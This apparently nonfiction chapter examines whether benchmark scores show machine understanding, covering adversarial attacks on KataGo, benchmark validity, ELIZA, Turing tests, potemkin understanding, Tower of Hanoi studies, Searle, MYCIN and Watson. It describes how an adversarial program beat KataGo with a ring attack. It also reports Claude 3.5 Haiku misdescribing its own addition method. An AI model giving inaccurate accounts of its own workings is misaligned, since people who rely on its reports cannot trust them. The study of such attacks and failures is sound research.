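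The attacker's first trick looked like a technicality. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the attacker got it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues added a rule restricting when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost 1,000 out of 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training had taken.

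The new attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, already enough to be much stronger than any person. More thinking time helped KataGo only a little. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. (The margin of error on 50 games is about 12 points either way.)

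A player captures a connected group of stones in Go by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker leaves a small group of its own stones for KataGo to surround, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. An amateur can see the danger, but KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often reflected the threat only one move before it lost the ring.

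*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a reason for this weakness suggested by KataGo's developer, David Wu. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from neighbouring points. The network may have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on larger groups. In a ring of stones, for instance, information passed from stone to stone could travel all the way round and come back, causing the network to count the same safe points twice.

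Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution explains the weakness by building a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It also lost to the ring attack, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, and neither side ever exploits it.

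The attacking program beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but it was a poor player and lost to human amateurs. People could also carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

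### Defences that stopped the last attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start a small share of its practice games, 0.08 per cent at first. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. But the attacker began to win again after the researchers trained it further against the new version. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences.

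| Defence | Attack | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, version of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, version of December 2023 | A new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, version of May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
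| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. Against the version that had been through nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Each defence also made a successful attack harder to produce. Any one attack was easy to stop once the defenders had examples of it, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety might eventually work, though nobody had managed it by 2024. The different rings look much alike to a person and call for the same response, but KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately.

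The contest was lopsided, because KataGo's attacker could practise without limit against an opponent that never changed. A human champion might also have exploitable habits if a rival could play a frozen copy of him for months. But a champion who lost a game to the ring attack would watch for rings in the next one, and even a novice can learn to defend against it from a short explanation.

"Superhuman at Go" still describes KataGo fairly if it means that the program beats the best people when both sides simply try to play well. It doesn't mean that no person can beat it. This distinction matters little to a player who uses KataGo to analyse games, but it would matter a great deal if a similar program controlled something that people had a reason to attack.

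KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. So long and successful use is weak evidence about how a system performs in the worst case. Their result shows that a system can be far above human level on average and still have a glaring weakness, but because it is limited to Go, it doesn't show how often other systems do.

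### How benchmark designers defend their tests

Designers can avoid some of these problems by stating what a benchmark measures and giving reasons to believe it. To check how often they do this, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 specialists reviewed the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks for language models.

About 78 per cent of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered any evidence or argument that the test measured the ability. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent reported statistical tests or margins of error when comparing models.

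The choice of questions was another common weakness. About 12 per cent of the benchmarks used only the questions that were easiest to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on it doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. A random sample from a clearly defined range of problems would be better evidence, even with fewer questions.

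A benchmark may be good even if its paper offers no argument for it, so Branford and Kraft are too harsh when they cite this review to support their view that the lack of validation makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues themselves work through GSM8K and judge it generally valid as a measure of school maths, despite contamination and the lack of any analysis of the models' mistakes. They are more doubtful that the same score measures logical reasoning. The review is also limited because it left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and because its reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper.

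### Calculating validity

Psychologists also use data to check what a test measures. If two tests both measure mathematical ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and the two sets of scores should agree with each other more closely than with scores on a history quiz. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applies this reasoning to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 kinds of puzzle, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

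The usual method is factor analysis, which tries to explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. For each model and test, it assumes that

score = *L*₁*f*₁ + *L*₂*f*₂ + … + error

where each *f* is the strength of one hidden ability in that model, and each *L* is how much the test depends on that ability. The method works out both from the pattern of scores. If two maths tests depend heavily on the same ability and a history quiz doesn't, that is evidence that the maths tests measure something in common.

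With language models, size gets in the way. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so factor analysis tends to find one enormous "general ability" that may be little more than size. Kearns therefore builds size into the model:

*f* = *w* × log(*n*) + remainder

where *n* is the number of adjustable values in the language model and *w* is how strongly that ability grows with size. He also replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve:

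score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's combined ability for that test, *b* is the test's difficulty, *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability, and *c* is the score from pure guessing. On a true-or-false test *c* is 0.5, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 75 per cent.

Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant ability that accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tests had in common. Kearns's version found three sizeable ones, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. The first mattered most for tasks such as counting objects, the second for sarcasm and common-sense causes, and the third for keeping track of many steps.

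Kearns concludes that the single general ability was mostly a stand-in for size. His own results make this less certain. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same split, of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve seems to account for most of it.

He also tested whether the hidden abilities predict performance on a new task. He left out one of the 19 tasks and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the weaker 80 per cent of models to learn how scores on the missing task depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that also used scores from other tasks, and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 could easily be due to chance.

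Both methods that used scores from other tasks had less than half the average error of the method that used size alone, which suggests that test scores help predict performance on tasks outside the test. But Kearns's predictions were much better for some tasks than for others. The "new" tasks were also all multiple-choice puzzles from the same collection, so his results are not evidence that puzzle scores predict performance at work such as running a payroll.

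### Whether to give machines human tests

Some researchers think people should stop giving AI systems tests designed for humans. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot is dead.

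Their argument rests on how psychologists make tests. They write questions for a particular population, try them on a sample, and keep the ones whose answers vary together in the way their theory predicts. A score gets its meaning from those patterns. To use a test on another group, researchers need *measurement invariance*, which means that two test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores needn't mean equal levels of the trait.

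A language model can score like a typical person on a personality test even if its answers don't depend on the questions. Many such tests pair statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", which people answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The scorer reverses the second answer, so that a 4 becomes a 2. A model that answers 4 to everything therefore averages exactly 3 on every trait with equal numbers of normal and reversed statements. Average human scores in one large sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's scores would look typical.

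Ability tests are harder to pass by accident, but it can still be unclear what a pass shows. Someone who can multiply six-digit numbers mentally is probably good at other kinds of mathematics, but the same inference doesn't hold for a calculator. An examiner who relied only on how abilities go together in people would overrate the calculator, and may misjudge a language model too.

A score can still be useful without measuring a human trait. Kearns found that models' scores on some tasks help to predict their scores on others, whether or not the models have anything like human reasoning. His method also partly does what Sühr and colleagues ask for, since he worked out what the scores mean from a population of language models instead of assuming they mean what they do for people. He too warns against applying theories of human ability to models unchanged.

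Giving up human tests would also remove the human baselines needed to check whether a machine is better than people. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be informative, and object mainly to treating a score as proof that the machine has a human trait. GPT-4's bar exam result is direct evidence of how well it answers bar exam questions, provided the questions weren't in its training data. The result is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 has the other abilities that people with such a score usually have, such as noticing that a client has left something out.

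## Performance and understanding

People who hear that GPT-4 passed the bar exam often conclude that it understands the law. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. People who can do X understand X.
2. The system does X.
3. So the system understands X.

The first line is only about people, so the conclusion doesn't follow without the further premise that doing X is as good a sign of understanding in the system as in a person. A critic can attack that premise, deny that the system really does X, or point out that some people do X without understanding it.

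### ELIZA and its users

Many people first drew this conclusion about a computer from its conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the first chatbot between 1964 and 1966 and named it after Eliza Doolittle, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist.

According to Weizenbaum's paper, *ELIZA*, the program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, cut the sentence into pieces with a "decomposition rule" attached to that keyword, and built a reply from the pieces with a "reassembly rule". One decomposition rule for the keyword "you" matched any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the rule cut the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule put the third piece between "What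 makes you think I" and "you", so the reply was "What makes you think I hate you". The same rules would turn "Perhaps you zorp me" into "What makes you think I zorp you".

If ELIZA found no keyword, it replied with a remark such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum had it play a therapist because a therapist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant.

In a 1976 book, Joseph Weizenbaum described how people reacted to his conversation program, ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he proposed recording people's conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He wrote that a short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". That may be too strong, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the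 diary understands them. But some psychiatrists hoped the program would grow into an automatic therapist, which is harder to explain in that way. The habit of crediting a simple program with a mind is now called the ELIZA effect.

Researchers can mislead themselves too. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about programmers who named parts of their programs after mental faculties. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints this advice, which applies equally to the text that today's models write before answering, which companies call "thinking". If that text were called G0034, models would still solve more problems when they write it, but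 whether they think would be an open question.

### A boy from Odessa and a frightened chatbot

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes. In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London and turned this forecast into a pass mark of fooling 30 per cent of the judges. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of the 30 judges, and the university announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

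Eugene's programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor English and gaps in knowledge. With 30 judges, the result had a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Turing was also predicting how well machines would do by 2000, not setting a threshold for intelligence.

Eight years later a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told the Washington Post that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient, meaning that it had feelings. He published an edited conversation in which the model's replies described a deep fear of being switched off. Google said the evidence didn't support his claim, and later dismissed him. Having feelings is different from understanding, but Lemoine's inference had the same form, going from the fact that people who talk this way about death are afraid of it to the conclusion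 that LaMDA was afraid too.

Lemoine had asked LaMDA whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. The question cued the answer, much as von Osten's posture cued Clever Hans. As a control, the writer Janelle Shane asked GPT-3, a similar model, what it was like to be a squirrel, and it answered as a squirrel. Her experiment shows that such replies are very poor evidence of sentience, because a model will produce them whether or not they are true, but it doesn't prove that LaMDA felt nothing.

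### A controlled Turing test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a much better experiment than the one at Reading. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system side by side, then had to pick the person. An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time. Jones and Bergen fixed their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games.

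Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, knows internet culture and usually replies in fewer than five words. The test included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

| AI system | Undergraduates picked it as the human | Online participants picked it as the human |
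|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators pick it about as often as they pick the person. Like the early definition of parity in translation, that standard is easiest to meet in a small study. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 was picked by online participants at a rate not significantly below half. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish from only 36 games. Judges were right in 47 per cent of them and wrong in 44 per cent, with a margin of error of about 16 points. Interrogators in both of Jones and Bergen's groups, however, chose GPT-4.5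 with the persona significantly more often than they chose the real person.

(By the Reading pass mark of 30 per cent, ELIZA very nearly passed among the online participants, six decades after Weizenbaum wrote it.)

The test gave little information about understanding, mainly because few interrogators tested for it. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The persona raised GPT-4.5's overall rate from 36 to 73 per cent without making the model any more knowledgeable. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than the real person in the same game. This is a good answer to the objection that the interrogators were simply gullible, but a weaker one to the objection that they were judging style, since the real person was also competing on style.

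Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system is, and only indirectly how intelligent it is. Interrogators who picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something were right unusually often. A machine with superhuman knowledge would have to hide it to pass, so the test is badly suited to checking claims of superhuman intelligence.

### Knowing and showing

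Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a 2020 article that people who compare humans with machines neglect the distinction between competence and performance, which psychologists and linguists routinely use. *Competence* is what someone knows or can do, while *performance* is what they do on a particular occasion, when tiredness, a bad memory or an awkward test may get in the way. A toddler who can't yet say a word may still show that they understand it by pointing to the right picture.

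Judging competence by performance can lead to hasty conclusions in both directions. ELIZA replied well with almost no competence, but a machine can also be competent and fail to show it. For example, image programs sometimes label meaningless patterns as ordinary objects, which seems to prove that they see nothing like people do. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such patterns and asked them to guess the program's label, they often could. Part of the apparent gap came from the test, because a person can say "that's nothing, though it looks a bit like a bagel", while the program had to choose a label.

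Firestone proposes giving humans and machines the same constraints before concluding anything about their abilities. Without a rule like this, anyone can excuse any failure as "mere performance" and dismiss any success as a trick. Anyone who excuses a failure this way should also predict that it will disappear when the tester removes the obstacle.

### Defining a haiku and writing one

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) challenges the premise that exams that work on people also work on machines. It argues that an exam can test a person's understanding with a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake.

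They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that sorts possible examples into valid and invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

if *f* is a human interpretation and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept, but a machine might answer them all correctly and still have it wrong, if it can misunderstand in ways that people don't. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that supposedly lined Catherine the Great's route.

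Researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

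The reported failure rates are 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The researchers scaled the classification rate so that 1 means guessing on a yes-or-no question, so 0.55 corresponds to wrong answers about 28 per cent of the time. That is still high, given that the models had just defined the concept correctly.

The whole argument depends on people who can define a concept also being able to use it. The researchers support this with examples of mistakes no informed person would make, but they didn't measure how often people who give good definitions make other mistakes on the same questions. We therefore don't know whether the models get more wrong than people would. Plenty of students can define iambic pentameter and still write a bad line of it, and even experts may disagree on how to label psychological biases in Reddit posts, which was one of the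 tasks.

A separate test avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers asked a model to write an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later asked the same model whether the text was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Even in early 2025, then, only some language models were incoherent in this way. A consistent model can still be inaccurate, however, and DeepSeek-R1 had a failure rate of 0.47 on classification.

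### The Tower of Hanoi

Mancoridis and colleagues warn against inferring understanding from success. A dispute that began in June 2025 was about inferring its absence from failure.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of discs of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disc at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the third peg, and moves the others on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.

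In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight discs. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for much more. Telling them the solution method hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems and might be facing fundamental barriers.

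A fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero looks like the point at which understanding runs out. Simple arithmetic can produce the same picture. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the puzzle with probability

*p*^(2^*n* − 1)

| Discs | Moves | Completed runs at 99.9% per move | Completed runs at 99.99% per move | Length of answer, at 10 tokens a move |
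|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically none | 4% | 327,670 |

A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would seem to lose the ability to solve the Tower of Hanoi between 8 and 12 discs, even though it followed the same method equally well throughout.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, adds that some of the puzzles were impossible to pass. A move takes about ten tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), so the answer for 15 discs is around five times the 64,000 tokens Apple allowed. In the River Crossing puzzle, six or more pairs of people can't get across with a boat for three, yet Apple marked the models wrong for failing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes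 the same criticism. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials to give a firm figure.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers of more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but stood by the rest. A tower of eight discs takes only 255 moves, well within the limit, and the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the failures start before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short to avoid writing too much. Cutting answers short could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move a sixth of the way through.

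Independent errors don't explain the failure either. If errors were independent, a model that goes wrong after about 40 moves would get each move right roughly 97.5 per cent of the time. At that rate it would solve a five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five discs nearly every time. Apple's researchers had therefore found a real effect, because the model's accuracy per move must have been worse on the bigger puzzle, even though the rule for choosing a move is exactly the same.

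It is less clear what Shojaee and colleagues had found. A person who understands the puzzle perfectly would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves without discs or paper, and the study compared the models only with one another. The researchers didn't let the models write programs because the standard program is probably in the training data, and they are right that reciting it would show little. But their own test can fail a model that has the right method and makes a mistake writing out the moves. A puzzle with an altered rule would be more informative than either test, because the model couldn't have memorised the program and the solution could be short.

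### How models did in 2026

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, separated knowing the method from carrying it out by giving models the winning strategy and asking for one move at a time, without any record of earlier moves. On towers of up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong no more than 8 per cent of the time on any move. Because such mistakes are scattered, software can request each move several times and take the most common answer. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to solve a 20-disc tower, which takes more than a million moves, without an error.

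Voting didn't work on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of counters have to swap places. The models made most moves almost perfectly, but on a few "hard steps" o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2, both running at low reasoning effort, were wrong more than half the time and repeated the same mistake however often they were asked. A person who did this would seem to have misunderstood a rule. But GPT-5.2 often got the same move right if it started a few moves earlier. Firestone's advice applies here, because even a consistent failure often disappeared when the testers changed how they asked.

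Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 per cent. Every model solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved any at the fourth, and almost all the models failed almost every Sudoku. The researchers argue that a model that really reasoned would get worse gradually, so abrupt failure suggests pattern matching. But their paper also includes the formula for compounding errors, which predicts that even a model that is equally good at every step would fail abruptly.

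Other results from 2026 are more favourable. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro does well at rearranging stacks of blocks, one of Apple's four puzzles. It still did well when the problem was disguised so that it no longer looked like one about blocks, which is evidence that it hadn't memorised the answer. The amount of reasoning it wrote also grew steadily with the length of the plan, whereas the models Apple tested wrote less as the puzzles got harder. GPT-6 Astra is newer than any model in these studies, so they don't show where the limits were by the end of 2026.

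### Searle's room and what is inside the machine

Some philosophers think no result of this kind could establish understanding. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, though he knows no Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the behaviour.

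The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that Searle, who follows the rulebook, is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and he would still understand no Chinese. His critics think a second mind would then be running on his brain without his knowing, which they find strange but possible. The thought experiment can't settle the disagreement, because each side relies on an intuition that the other doesn't share.

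Ned Block made a narrower point in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply as it is needed. It would pass the Turing test but have, he said, the intelligence of a toaster. This is a strong objection to *defining* intelligence as behaviour, but behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence. If the interrogator sends ten messages and each could be any of 1,000 sentences, the machine needs 1,000^10, or 10^30, stored replies. No machine could hold that many, so one that copes with unexpected conversations must be doing something cleverer than looking up replies.

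Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, doubt that machine understanding is a single yes-or-no question. In a 2023 article they cite a survey in which language researchers split 51 to 49 per cent over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. People rely on compact ideas of cause and effect, while language models draw on statistical patterns in far more text than anyone could read. On this view, an investigator should ask which kind of understanding a system has and what it is good for.

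Other researchers hope to settle whether a model understands by examining its internal activity. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different board, the model switched to moves that were legal on that board. The model was therefore using something like a picture of the board, which nobody could have established from its moves alone.

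Similar methods can also show that a model's internal picture of the world is wrong. Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, and his colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in New York until it gave almost perfect directions. The map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist. When they closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy dropped to about 67 per cent.

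Asking a model how it works is not a reliable way to find out. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When they asked the model for its method, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

People can agree on what the researchers found and still disagree about whether a system that adds in this way understands addition. Searle would regard any mechanism the researchers found as more symbol shuffling, while Mitchell and Krakauer could call it a different kind of understanding. Internal evidence can establish how a system gets its answers, but people have to decide beforehand which methods would count as understanding.

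### Whether a superhuman machine has to understand

A machine doesn't have to understand anything to be superhuman at a task. KataGo beats professionals at Go regardless of what it understands. If Claude wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and someone verified it, the proof would be sound even if neither Claude nor any human reader yet understood it.

Understanding matters when people extend a claim about performance to untested tasks. A passenger who says that a driver understands the city expects him to cope with a closed street. The taxi model gave excellent directions but handled closed streets much less well, so it might have been better than a cab driver on open roads without knowing New York.

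Anyone who claims that a model understands a task can replace the word "understands" with the predictions it stands for. Someone who says a model understands the Tower of Hanoi is predicting that it can handle a number of discs it hasn't seen, adapt to a fourth peg, find the mistake in someone else's solution and explain why the method works. A tester can check all of these without deciding whether Searle's Chinese room argument is right. A model might pass every test and still make a mistake when listing the 32,767 moves for 15 discs, so an employer who needs the list would do better to ask the model for a program that generates it.

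## From winning a contest to doing the job

The designer of a test chooses the problem, gathers the information needed to solve it and decides what counts as a right answer. At work, people usually have to do these things themselves. An exam question about a patient with an infection would supply the facts and ask which drug to prescribe. A specialist treating the same patient may also have to discover that the patient is taking another drug, decide whether to wait for a missing laboratory result, persuade a reluctant colleague, and take responsibility if the patient dies.

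The newsletter Understanding AI draws the same contrast for AI benchmarks, whose tasks are mostly well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a job, tasks depend on one another, goals change along the way, and colleagues disagree about what good work is.

Even when a test uses real work, a high overall score can hide poor results on rare cases. Suppose a machine and a doctor each judge the same 1,000 patients, of whom 990 have common conditions and 10 have a rare, dangerous one. The machine gets 20 of the common cases and 9 of the rare ones wrong, while the doctor gets 40 of the common cases and 3 of the rare ones wrong. The machine is more accurate overall, at 97.1 per cent against 95.7, but a hospital that replaced the doctor with it would miss three times as many of the dangerous cases.

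### An antibiotic adviser that stayed in the laboratory

MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that recommended antibiotics, worked backwards from the choice of drug. That choice depended on the likely organism, so the program looked for rules with conclusions about organisms, then prompted the doctor to say whether the conditions in those rules held. Each rule had a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion, and the program combined these numbers as it went.

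Victor Yu and colleagues at Stanford published a careful test of the computer program MYCIN in 1979. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a fellow in the specialty, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same information. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then judged all the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them, which gave each prescriber 80 ratings.

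| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 42.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten patients, so the study can't show that it was better. The study does support the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists for meningitis when given a written case. Without blinding, the specialists rating the prescriptions might have marked the computer's down, or up. Even the best-rated prescriptions failed to satisfy these experts about a third of the time, which shows how little they agreed.

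No hospital used MYCIN in routine care. A doctor had to type in everything the program asked for, and a consultation could easily take half an hour. It ran on a large shared computer that had no connection to the patient's records, and it covered only a few kinds of infection, so the doctor first had to suspect one of those. People also worried about who would be responsible if its advice harmed someone. Only the narrow coverage was a limit on what MYCIN knew, so the other obstacles would have remained even if it had prescribed perfectly.

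### Watson leaves the studio

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. The show's clues are full of puns and hints, and Watson had no internet connection during the game.

David Ferrucci and his team at IBM had built it to produce many possible answers and then rank them. Watson analysed the clue, searched its stored texts, and drew up a list of candidates, often hundreds. For each candidate it looked for further evidence, and more than a hundred scoring programs rated how well that evidence fitted. One might check dates, another whether the candidate was the right kind of thing. Watson turned the scores into a confidence with a formula of this kind:

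confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …))

Each *s* is one program's score, and each *w* is a weight learned from past clues with known answers. Watson pressed the buzzer if its confidence in its best candidate answer was above a threshold that depended on the state of the game.

The method could produce mistakes that surprised viewers. One clue under the heading "U.S. Cities" described a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and another after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. It had learned from old games that category headings are an unreliable guide, so it gave this one little weight. Its confidence was low, though, and it had bet only $947.

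IBM then applied Watson to cancer care, where there was no comparable answer key to train it on. Doctors often disagree about treatment, and nobody knows what would have happened to a patient on a different drug. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the product, Watson for Oncology, largely on invented patients and the treatments they preferred for them. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson suggested treating a man who was bleeding severely with a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The cancer centre said this was a hypothetical case from testing, and the reporters found no evidence that a patient had been harmed.

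Watson had better results at a hospital group in Bangalore, where its options included the treatment chosen by the hospital's own panel in 93 per cent of 638 breast cancer cases. But agreement with a panel doesn't show that patients live longer, and a hospital with a good panel gains little from a machine that agrees with it.

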